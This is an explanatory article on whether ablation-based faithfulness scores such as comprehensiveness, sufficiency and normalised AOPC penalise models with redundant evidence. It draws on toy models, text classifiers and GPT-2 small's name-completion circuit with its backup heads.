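# Do ablation-based faithfulness scores penalise redundant models?

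## What removal scores measure, and how redundancy lowers them

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produced a particular output from a particular input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give some uses for these explanations. A clinician can check whether a diagnosis rests on relevant evidence, and a US lender that turns down an application has to give the applicant its principal reasons. An explanation that misdescribes the model does harm in both cases, so researchers test explanations. Most automatic tests remove whatever the explanation picks out as important and measure how far the output falls. A large fall counts in the explanation's favour. But a model with the same evidence in two places may hardly react to losing one of them, so a correct explanation can earn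 a poor score.

### Explanations and faithfulness

Three kinds of explanation matter here. A ranking of input words gives each word a score for how much it contributed to the output, and the top few words together form a rationale. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, which users often read as an account of how the model reached that answer.

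Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did to reach its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it, which may be the worst case. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Removal is appealing because it tests the explanation against the model's behaviour instead of relying on human judgement.

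### What gets removed, and what replaces it

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, while others, called feed-forward layers or MLPs, work on one position at a time. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes how each component reads the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. A last step turns the stream into logits, one raw score for every possible next token, and the logits into probabilities.

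Ablation means replacing part of a model's input or internal activity with something uninformative. Zero ablation replaces a component's activity with zeros, mean ablation uses its average value over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on some other input. Testers usually delete or mask input words.

Zero is an arbitrary value for the model because nothing in training makes it neutral, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Mean and resample ablation keep the network closer to its normal activity, but they delete less. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that both methods remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and leave the rest in place.

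### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A removal score is a faithfulness score that depends on how much ablation changes the output. The two standard ones for text come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer. Here m(x) is the probability the model gives its predicted answer on input x, and r is the rationale.

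- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's probability for its original prediction when the top-ranked words are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, and lower is better. A variant called AOPC averages the drop over several amounts of removed text. Circuit researchers run similar tests on model components. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the full model's performance remains, or ablate the circuit and check that performance collapses. To test a chain of thought, experimenters remove or alter written steps and check whether the answer changes.

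Removal scores rest on the idea that if a part of the input mattered, removing it should change the output. DeYoung and colleagues also take a low comprehensiveness score to suggest that the rationale did not influence the prediction. This second inference needs an extra premise, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption. It holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. They note that the field relies on this assumption but do not endorse it.

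### An output that is on when A or B is on

The smallest case that breaks the premise is a model that outputs 1 when input A or B is on, and 0 otherwise. It ignores a third input, C. When all three are on, removing either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other is still there. Removing both changes the output to 0. This is redundancy, where two or more parts each carry enough evidence to produce the output. Its opposite is concentrated reliance, where the output depends on one or a few parts.

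| Model | Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output needs A or B | A | 0 | 0 |
| Output needs A or B | A and B together | 1 | 0 |
| Output needs A or B | C | 0 | 1 |
| Output needs A only | A | 1 | 0 |
| Output needs both A and B | A | 1 | 1 |

In the redundant model, A scores no better on comprehensiveness than C, which the model never uses, but A scores better than C on sufficiency. In the last row, A scores worse on sufficiency than on comprehensiveness, because A alone cannot produce the output.

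A defender of comprehensiveness can reasonably reply that "A" is an incomplete explanation of the redundant model, and that the complete one, "A and B together", gets the full score. DeYoung and colleagues describe the score as a check on whether the rationale includes all the features needed for the prediction, and on that reading a 0 for "A" is correct. This defence is weaker in practice for two reasons. Many searches ablate one component at a time, so they never reach the row where both are removed. Rationales also usually have a fixed length. When DeYoung and colleagues turn a word ranking into a rationale, they cut it at the average length of the human-marked evidence for that dataset. If a review states its verdict in ten places and the cut leaves room for three, no choice of words can score well.

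Giving A and B numerical weights doesn't help. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a third measure, infidelity, which tests whether the weights add up to the change in output that a removal causes. No pair of weights can pass this test for every removal from the A-or-B model, because removing A alone requires a weight of 0 for A, removing B alone requires 0 for B, and removing both requires the two weights to sum to 1.

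Real networks produce graded outputs, and the scale used to measure them can cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a classifier sums its evidence into a total z and converts that into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z). Let z start at −2, and let A and B add 6 each. With both present, z is 10 and the probability is above 0.9999. Without A it is still 0.98, and without either it is 0.12. A therefore looks nearly worthless when measured by comprehensiveness, which uses probabilities, even though it supplies half of the rise in z.

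### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers encountered this problem long before network ablation. David Lewis's 1973 theory, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), starts from causal dependence, in which one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Lawyers call this the but-for test. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) remarks that the test is hard to fault when it identifies a cause, but that it identifies too few. If Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose of poison, the test counts neither dose as a cause of his death because neither was necessary, even though both women poisoned him.

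Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies this point to neural networks. Ablating a component is a but-for test of that component, so it should miss the same causes. Mueller distinguishes two patterns.

In an example of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If one throw is removed, the bottle still shatters, so the test counts neither throw as a cause. This is the A-or-B case, and Mueller expects it to be a real risk in networks, where many neurons act at once and engineers can prune or compress a model without losing much performance.

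In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where it had been. If Suzy had missed, Billy's rock would have broken it. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption. These are attention heads that contribute little in the intact model and more once another head is ablated. Researchers first described them in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The main head is like Suzy's rock, because the backup has almost no effect on the output while the main head is active. The encyclopedia's other example, of an assassin who holds fire on seeing a partner shoot, is perhaps closer, because the alternative process stops early there too.

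According to Mueller, simple ablation finds the preempting cause and misses only the backup. That holds if the backup compensates for only part of the loss when the main head is ablated. If it compensated fully, the output would not change, and the test would miss both.

Mueller heavily qualifies the overdetermination half of the argument because, as of 2024, nobody had shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push toward the same output, their effects usually add, so each has a measurable effect that a single ablation can detect. This is unsurprising given the architecture, since *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the residual stream as a sum of contributions with an approximately linear map to the logits.

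Later measurements mostly agree, with reservations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons in small language models. On two-step questions (who is the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*?), Yavuz overwrote neurons with their values from the first step alone, which pushed the answer from "Scar" toward "Simba". A simple sum of single-neuron effects, scaled down by about a fifth, accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the variation between subsets. At most 11 of 660 pairs interacted strongly. But the method selected neurons largely by their individual effects, measured or estimated, so it would tend to exclude neurons that matter only jointly with others.

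Yavuz found that in 17 of the 28 cases where disturbing the full group flipped the answer, disturbing either of two subsets with no neuron in common was enough to flip it. This is easy to misread as overdetermination, but in an overdetermined case such as the bottle, disturbing one cause doesn't change the outcome, because the other cause still produces it.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports contrasting evidence from a language model with a custom logic-based layer. Ablating a single unit changed next-token predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat (a unit of log-probability), while ablating a whole block hurt predictions more than the separate ablations combined. The paper describes this as "redundancy, not irrelevance" and recommends removing a feature from all its carriers at once. It is unclear how far this applies to standard architectures.

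### Four reasons for a small fall

So a small fall has at least four possible causes. The explanation may be wrong, the evidence may be redundant, the network may repair itself, or the ablated input may be so unusual that the output means little.

The test is meant to catch wrong explanations, like C in the table. Redundancy exists before any ablation, so B does the same work whether or not A is present. In self-repair, by contrast, other parts of the network change after an ablation and offset some of the loss. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) concludes that measured importance reflects this compensation as much as the component's own role.

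The word "repair" is disputed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gradually weakened a signal in four language models instead of deleting it. If some backup switched on at a threshold, the response of later components should have shown a bend. They found roughly straight lines, and concluded that many of those components already oppose the signal in the intact model, so ablation only removes that opposition. Under either account, the model itself makes the fall measured by the removal score smaller.

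Unusual inputs are the hardest of the four to interpret. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from questions about a passage. One model still gave the right answer when "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People shown such shortened questions mostly could not answer them. High confidence on a fragment like that is poor evidence that the deleted words were irrelevant to the original prediction.

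Strange inputs can also exaggerate the fall. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, the loss of information the model was using, from spoofing, where the replacement value misleads the model. To minimise spoofing, they replaced each component with the constant that did the least damage. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the loss for the median component was then 11 per cent of the loss under zero ablation, 18 per cent of that under resampling and 33 per cent of that under mean ablation. Most of what the usual methods measured was therefore spoofing. In a separate test by Yavuz on capital cities, zeroing 12 neurons cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27 per cent, but swapping in their values from other questions changed almost nothing, because those neurons held nearly the same value on every question.

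### Explanation or model

A removal score therefore depends on the explanation, the model and the method of ablation. DeYoung and colleagues acknowledged the dependence on the model from the start, and for this reason reported scores for randomly chosen words as a reference point. Miller and colleagues documented the dependence on the ablation method for circuits. The standard scores can also disagree with each other. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that choosing between these scores means deciding what the explanation is supposed to claim.

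A small drop after removal refutes the claim that the output would change without this part, even if the model is redundant. Someone who wants to switch a behaviour off needs to know this. But a small drop is much weaker evidence against the claim that the model used the part. Suppose two models give the same answers and have equally accurate explanations, but one relies on a single cue and the other holds that cue twice. If the second model's explanation scores lower, it is unclear whether the score is measuring the explanation or the model.

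## Text classifiers with words deleted

A text classifier sorts a passage into one of a few classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a large classifier's decision, so a poor removal score could mean that the explanation was wrong. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using four toy models small enough to analyse exactly. They then looked for the same pattern in real language models.

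### The area over the perturbation curve

Suppose an explanation ranks the N words of a review from most to least important. Delete the top word and note how far the output falls. Delete the second word as well, note the total fall, and go on until no words remain. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average of those N falls:

AOPC = (1/N) × Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x without the first i words in the order)]

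Here f(x) is the model's output on the whole text. In this averaged form, comprehensiveness deletes the most important word first, and sufficiency deletes the least important word first, leaving the top-ranked words until last. The two scores differ only in the order of deletion, so the best possible comprehensiveness is the highest AOPC any order can reach, and the best possible sufficiency is the lowest.

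### Four toy models

Each toy model has four inputs, and with all four on it outputs 1.

- f1 = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄
- f2 = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄
- f3 = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)
- f4 = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

The weights are the correct explanation for both f1 and f2. For f1, comprehensiveness deletes x₄, x₂, x₁ and x₃ in that order, and the cumulative falls are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For f2, the order is x₃, x₄, x₂, x₁, and the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Sufficiency deletes them in the reverse order. The falls are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 for f1, which average 0.50, and 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 for f2, which average 0.35.

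So f2 gets the better score on both measures, although neither explanation contains any error. The only difference is that f2 puts 70 per cent of its weight on one input. Neither model is redundant, since every input with a weight makes its own contribution. Spreading the weight out is therefore enough to worsen both scores, even without redundancy. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be a good property in a model, but they would measure it separately from faithfulness, using entropy (how evenly the weight is spread).

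The OR model (f3) and the AND model (f4) have no single weight per input, so Edin and colleagues searched all possible deletion orders for the highest and lowest AOPC. In the OR model, deleting x₁ alone does nothing, because x₂ keeps the 0.7 in the output. The highest AOPC comes from deleting x₁ and x₂ first, with falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0. The lowest comes from deleting one input from each pair first, in the order x₃, x₁, x₄, x₂, with falls of 0, 0, 0.3 and 1.0.

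In the AND model, one deletion removes a whole pair's contribution. Deleting x₁ and then x₃ gives falls of 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, which have the highest average of any deletion order. Deleting both members of the smaller pair first gives falls of 0.3, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.0, which have the lowest.

| Model | Best comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Best sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| f1, weight spread out | 0.75 | 0.50 |
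| f2, weight concentrated | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| f3, OR | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| f4, AND | 0.925 | 0.65 |

The direction of the bias therefore depends on the score. The redundant OR model scores 0.325 worse than the AND model on comprehensiveness and 0.325 better on sufficiency, so only comprehensiveness penalises redundancy here.

Redundancy should produce good sufficiency and poor comprehensiveness, but researchers sometimes read that combination as a sign of a bad explanation. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which studies how language models justify their answers about texts in various languages, interprets it this way when the explanation is in English and the text is in another language. If the quoted evidence is enough for the prediction but not necessary for it, the paper treats the quotations as tidy summaries that "do not reflect the model's actual decision cues". That may be right for those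 models, but an accurate quotation from a text that makes its point twice would get the same pair of scores.

### Twelve trained models

The real classifiers were twelve public models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all fairly small by current standards. Their training data came from five datasets. Yelp, IMDB and SST-2 consist of reviews. The task in AG-News is to identify the topic of a news item, and the task in SNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

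Edin and colleagues could search every deletion order for Yelp reviews of at most 12 words and find the exact limits for each of six models. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp, so a comprehensiveness of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the RoBERTa and poor for the BERT. They also found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compare models by raw AOPC, several of them to argue that a training method makes a model more interpretable. Those conclusions may be true, but the raw scores do not establish them.

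It is unclear how much of the gap between 0.3 and 0.8 comes from redundancy. Confidence also affects the scores, because a probability that starts at 0.6 can drop by less than one that starts at 0.99.

Researchers have continued to compare raw scores between models. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models and compared comprehensiveness and sufficiency before and after. The team, two of whom had also worked on *Normalized AOPC*, concluded that this pruning often makes explanations less faithful.

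On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Tropeano and colleagues found that removing a single layer from Llama-3 left its accuracy at 82 per cent but cut comprehensiveness from 0.384 to 0.088. With four layers removed, comprehensiveness was 0.342. A change in how the model responds to deleted words seems at least as likely a cause as the explanation method failing with one layer missing and recovering with four missing. They point out that pruning tends to make models less confident, and that lower confidence by itself tends to lower both scores.

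Deleting the same text may change two models' inputs in different ways. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) describes this problem in models that read DNA. The usual test replaces one letter of the sequence at a time with N, for "unknown". DNABERT-2 groups letters into longer tokens, and the Ns break up these groups. Masking 20 to 50 letters made its input 1.28 to 1.67 times as long. Its score therefore reflects both the lost evidence and a change in how the input is divided. This change does not happen in HyenaDNA, the model DNABERT-2 was compared with.

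### Scoring against the best and worst order

The remedy that Edin and colleagues propose is to place each score between the limits for that model and that input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC)

The paper's algorithm uses this form, but the displayed equation subtracts the highest AOPC in the numerator, which looks like a misprint. With this remedy, the correct explanation of each of the two linear toy models gets the best possible scores, a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

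Finding the limits is the slow part. The exact version tries all N! orders of a text's N words, which is about 479 million for 12 words. A faster version uses beam search, which builds an order one word at a time and keeps only the B best partial orders at each step. It needs about B × N² runs of the model. With B = 5 and BERT on one high-end graphics processor, it took about a minute for a text of a hundred words and about ten minutes for one of 512 tokens. On short reviews, it ranked models and methods almost exactly as the exact version did.

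The AG-News models were an exception and needed B = 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words there matter only when deleted together, but they did not test this. The OR model shows how this would mislead the search. No single deletion changes its output, so a search that keeps only one partial order has no basis for choosing its first deletion. If it picks x₃, it will delete x₄ next and report an upper limit of 0.4, when the true limit is 0.6. Redundancy can therefore make the correction less reliable or increase the computation it needs.

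They ranked the models and the explanation methods before and after normalising, to see what it changed. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
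| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising the scores mostly reorders the models rather than the methods, although on SNLI the models' sufficiency ranking did not change at all. On the three review datasets, the models' comprehensiveness ranking changed fairly little, while their sufficiency ranking changed much more.

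The ranking of the methods is stable largely because of arithmetic. For one model and one input, the same two limits apply to every explanation method, so normalising shifts and stretches all the scores alike and cannot change their order. The order can change only when researchers average over many inputs with different limits. This is a good defence of using raw scores to choose between explanation methods on a single model, which is their most common use. But it also means that if comprehensiveness ranks two explanations of the same prediction wrongly, the normalised version will too.

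### What normalising leaves in place

The OR and AND models show that normalised scores can still mislead when researchers compare models. For both models, the Shapley value, a standard rule for sharing out credit, divides each weight equally between its two inputs, giving 0.35 each to x₁ and x₂ and 0.15 each to x₃ and x₄. This explanation is equally good for both models, though equally incomplete, because a list of weights cannot express "and" or "or".

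| Model | Comprehensiveness, raw | Comprehensiveness, normalised | Sufficiency, raw | Sufficiency, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f3, OR | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| f4, AND | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

The AND model looks better explained than the OR model on raw comprehensiveness, but worse explained on normalised comprehensiveness. Normalising also reverses the ranking on sufficiency, so it changes the direction of the bias without removing it.

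This happens because, in each of these two models, no single order is best on both scores. In the OR model, the best order for comprehensiveness puts x₁ and x₂ at the top. The best order for sufficiency puts one input from each pair at the top, because those two are enough to keep the output at 1. These two orders are a small example of the disagreement between scores that Shanklin and colleagues proved possible.

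The same caution applies to the gaps that remain between real models after normalising. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best explanation method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT trained on IMDB and 0.44 for a RoBERTa trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suggest that this RoBERTa may not fit the assumptions of current explanation methods, such as that words act independently. That is plausible, but the toy models differ by 0.27 on the same measure even though their explanations are equally good, so part of the 0.31 gap between BERT and RoBERTa could have a similar cause.

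The normalised score is undefined when the inputs are completely redundant. Suppose the output is 1 when any of four inputs is on. The first three deletions leave the output at 1 and the fourth takes it to 0, so every deletion order has an AOPC of (0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.25. The highest and lowest values are therefore equal, which makes the normalised score zero divided by zero.

The four inputs are interchangeable, so when they are the only inputs, no order is better than any other and there is nothing to measure. But real texts also contain words that the model ignores. If we add four of these, the output falls only when the last redundant word is deleted, so AOPC depends entirely on that word's place in the ranking. Comprehensiveness is 0.625, the highest possible, when the redundant words take the top four places, and 0.125, the lowest possible, when the ignored words do. A ranking with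 three redundant words at the top and the fourth at the very bottom also gets 0.125.

An explanation that correctly names three of the four words thus has the same normalised comprehensiveness, 0, as one that names none. But the first gets the best possible sufficiency score and the second gets the worst, so if redundancy is suspected, both scores are worth checking before rejecting an explanation.

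### Predictions that never flip

Warnings against comparing models this way predate normalised AOPC. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) studied a related score called fidelity, which is computed by masking words, most important first, until the predicted class changes. Fidelity is 1 minus the share of words masked by then, averaged over many texts. If the class never changes, the share is 1 and the text contributes 0, the worst possible value, however good the explanation is.

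They compared one BERT model and one RoBERTa model on each of four datasets. On Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not, the two models were about equally accurate, with F1 scores (a measure that balances two kinds of error) of 90.3 and 90.7. BERT's predicted class never changed for 9 per cent of texts, and RoBERTa's never changed for 86 per cent. Fidelity, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 30.4 for BERT and 11.8 for RoBERTa.

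About 91 per cent of the comments in that dataset are inoffensive. Deleting words from an inoffensive comment rarely makes it toxic, so a model that keeps its answer is behaving correctly. Someone trying to change this RoBERTa's moderation decisions by removing a few well-chosen words would mostly fail, and the model's low score partly reflects that resistance. Crothers and colleagues therefore propose renaming the property the score measures to "sensitivity to iterative masking".

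If a classifier answers "not toxic" by default, that answer may require no evidence, so there may be no words in the text whose deletion would change it. This is not quite redundancy, but it has the same effect on the score.

Heavily masked text is also an odd input. In one of their examples, a model classified a review containing the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" as positive with 99.1 per cent confidence. Masking the three most important words lowered its confidence to 71.7 per cent, but masking two more raised it to 94.8 per cent. The explanation had apparently identified the right words, but the predicted class never changed, and the rebound would also lower an AOPC score.

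Their other results complicate the idea that a low score means a robust model. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks by including attacked examples in its training data. On a second set of online comments, it raised RoBERTa's fidelity on ordinary text from 5.0 to between 60.3 and 86.9, depending on the attack. If low fidelity simply meant robustness, one would expect this training to lower it. BERT's fidelity on SST-2, which was 49.1 before adversarial training, barely changed. Crothers and colleagues found no consistent relationship. With only one BERT and one RoBERTa per dataset, it is hard to separate the effect of the architecture from chance in training. They still consider such scores meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model.

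### Training the model on masked text

If masked text is unfamiliar to a model, one solution is to train the model on it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, did this by changing the last stage of RoBERTa's training. In each batch, they left half of the texts intact and masked a random share of the words, from none to all, in each of the others. They call the result a faithfulness-measurable model because masked text now resembles its training data.

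Across 16 datasets, accuracy on ordinary text did not drop. A statistical test of the model's internal activity found almost no sign that masked texts were unusual for it, except in a few cases where every word was masked. This is strong evidence against the objection about odd inputs. An older approach, remove and retrain, deletes the supposedly important words from the whole dataset and trains a new model on what remains. This also avoids odd inputs, but it tests a different model from the one people will use.

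The new training does not solve the problem of redundancy, as the paper acknowledges. Its test recomputes the explanation on the masked text after each round of masking, because redundant words would otherwise interfere with the result.

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) extended remove and retrain by recomputing the explanation after each round of removal. Their example is a short review: "The movie is great. I really liked it." An explanation may correctly pick out "great", but with that word masked, the second sentence still shows that the review is positive. A new explanation of the masked text can then pick out "liked", which the next round removes. In an artificial dataset with 16 features, four of which carried the same information, recomputing produced the ideal removal order and a fixed ranking did not. On long medical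 records with many repetitions, explanations based on gradients (how the output responds to tiny changes in the input) passed the test only with recomputing.

Recomputing changes what the test measures. The user of an explanation sees one ranking, made for the intact text, while the recomputed test scores a series of rankings, each made for a more heavily masked text. For the model whose output is on when A or B is on, a ranking that puts A first, the irrelevant C second and B last will pass as long as the same method ranks B first once A is masked. The recomputed test is useful to a researcher choosing a method, but a clinician who sees only the original ranking would still believe that C mattered more than B.

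Recomputing can also fail if the explanation method works by single deletions. Leave-one-out scores each word by masking it alone, so it gives A, B and C the same score of zero and may well remove C first. A method that uses beam search to look for the most damaging order avoids this.

In practice, the difference between leave-one-out and beam search was small. On SST-2, the area between the curve for random masking and the curve for the explanation was 51.6 percentage points for leave-one-out and 56.4 for beam search, in the versions that separate words for and against the prediction. Beam search also had an advantage because it optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Exact redundancy probably rarely hides a word completely in single-sentence reviews, at least in this model. Longer texts have more room for repetition, but beam search was too slow to run on the datasets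 with the longest texts.

Training on masked text could even make redundancy more common, because a model that has to classify reviews with random words missing will do better if it can use whatever evidence is left. Madsen and colleagues remark that the procedure can be seen as training for robustness. They report higher removal scores with it than under recomputed remove and retrain, for example 40.4 against 26.1 for one gradient method on SST-2, although more redundancy might be expected to lower the scores. They warn that the comparison is imperfect, and neither figure measures redundancy directly, so whether masked training increases redundancy is still an open question.

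### How many words the test keeps

Another way to soften the deletions is to make them random. In soft sufficiency, a word with an importance score of 0.8 has an 80 per cent chance of staying in the text, and the test measures how close the model's output stays to the original. As an unintended result, an explanation with high scores for every word keeps more of the text.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured how much this matters on IMDB reviews with Llama, Meta's open language model. Scores assigned at random kept 80 words on average and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, where higher is better. Six established explanation methods kept between 8 and 21 words and got between 0.032 and 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method beat random scores, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words. Random scores had no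 such lead on the corresponding measure, soft comprehensiveness.

Their correction raises all the scores in an explanation to the same power, chosen so that every explanation keeps the same expected share of the text. With this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency, averaged over five datasets, for both language models they tested. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat at least two of the eight real methods on each model.

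This bias affects comparisons between methods on a single model, where raw removal scores are otherwise easiest to defend. Redundant text probably adds to the problem. Random scores keep about half of the words, and half of a long review will often include its verdict, so a good explanation can do only a little better. Huang and Chan found that most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words were kept. They could not tell whether the methods had ranked the top words wrongly or the models needed more context.

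## GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit and its backup heads

A network's internal parts can also be redundant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, identified the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When they ablated the three heads that copy the name to the output, the model still favoured "Mary" almost as strongly as before.

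### How the circuit works

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time.

The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Some of them detect that one name occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads use this information to turn the name-mover heads' attention away from the repeated name. The name-mover heads then copy the other name to the output.

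The team found the name-movers with path patching. This method replaces a head's output with the one it produces on a prompt with three unrelated names, but lets the change reach the logits only through paths that contain no other attention head. It therefore measures the head's direct effect on the logits, whereas ordinary ablation measures the total effect, including any changes the head causes in later heads. Three heads had a large positive direct effect: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer).

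Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, strongly lowered the correct name's logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name-movers and guessed that they hedge the model's predictions. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that head 10.7 has a more general role. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

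### Finding the backups

Most classes of head in the circuit had several members, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name-movers. They ablated the three known name-movers together, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated path patching with those three still ablated, and found that other heads were now writing the name.

They kept the eight strongest of these that did not already belong to another class and called them backup name-movers, acknowledging that the cut-off was arbitrary. Four behave much like the original name-movers, two copy both names about equally, and the last two attend mainly to the repeated name. The team suspected, but did not test, that the backup heads were caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so rewards a model that can manage without any one of them.

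The backup heads account for only part of the compensation. McDougall and colleagues found that when the name-movers write a name, the backup heads attend to it less and the negative heads attend to it more. Ablating the name-movers reverses both effects, so the backups copy more of the name and the negative heads suppress less of it. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation on this task. They have less to oppose, rather than taking over another head's role, and Ahmad and colleagues found this kind of response in other models.

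### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three tests because the backup heads had shown that a circuit could perform well while omitting part of the mechanism. In the formulas below, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference when only the heads in brackets run normally and the rest are mean-ablated. C∖K is the circuit without the heads in some set K.

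- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The circuit alone should do the task about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. Removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model should leave them performing equally well.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other circuit heads for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Each head should matter at least once certain others have gone.

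Suppose a model runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and succeeds if either does. C₁ alone passes the faithfulness test perfectly, because it is enough for the model to succeed. It fails the completeness test when K is the whole of C₁, because removing K leaves nothing of the circuit while the model still has C₂. C₁ and C₂ together pass the minimality test, because removing a head from C₁ causes failure once C₂ is gone, even though it has no effect while C₂ is intact.

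Redundancy therefore lets an incomplete explanation pass the faithfulness test. It would also undermine a cruder minimality test that removed one head at a time, because every head in C₁ and C₂ would look unnecessary. The other two tests still work in principle, but they depend on finding the right subset K, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

The full circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, meaning it kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. A simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others had a gap of only 0.1, so the less complete circuit scored slightly better on this test.

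The score also depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues found that this circuit had a lower faithfulness score under resample ablation than under mean ablation, and that some variants of the test can give scores above 100 per cent or below zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a related artefact of mean ablation that can inflate the circuit's performance relative to the full model.

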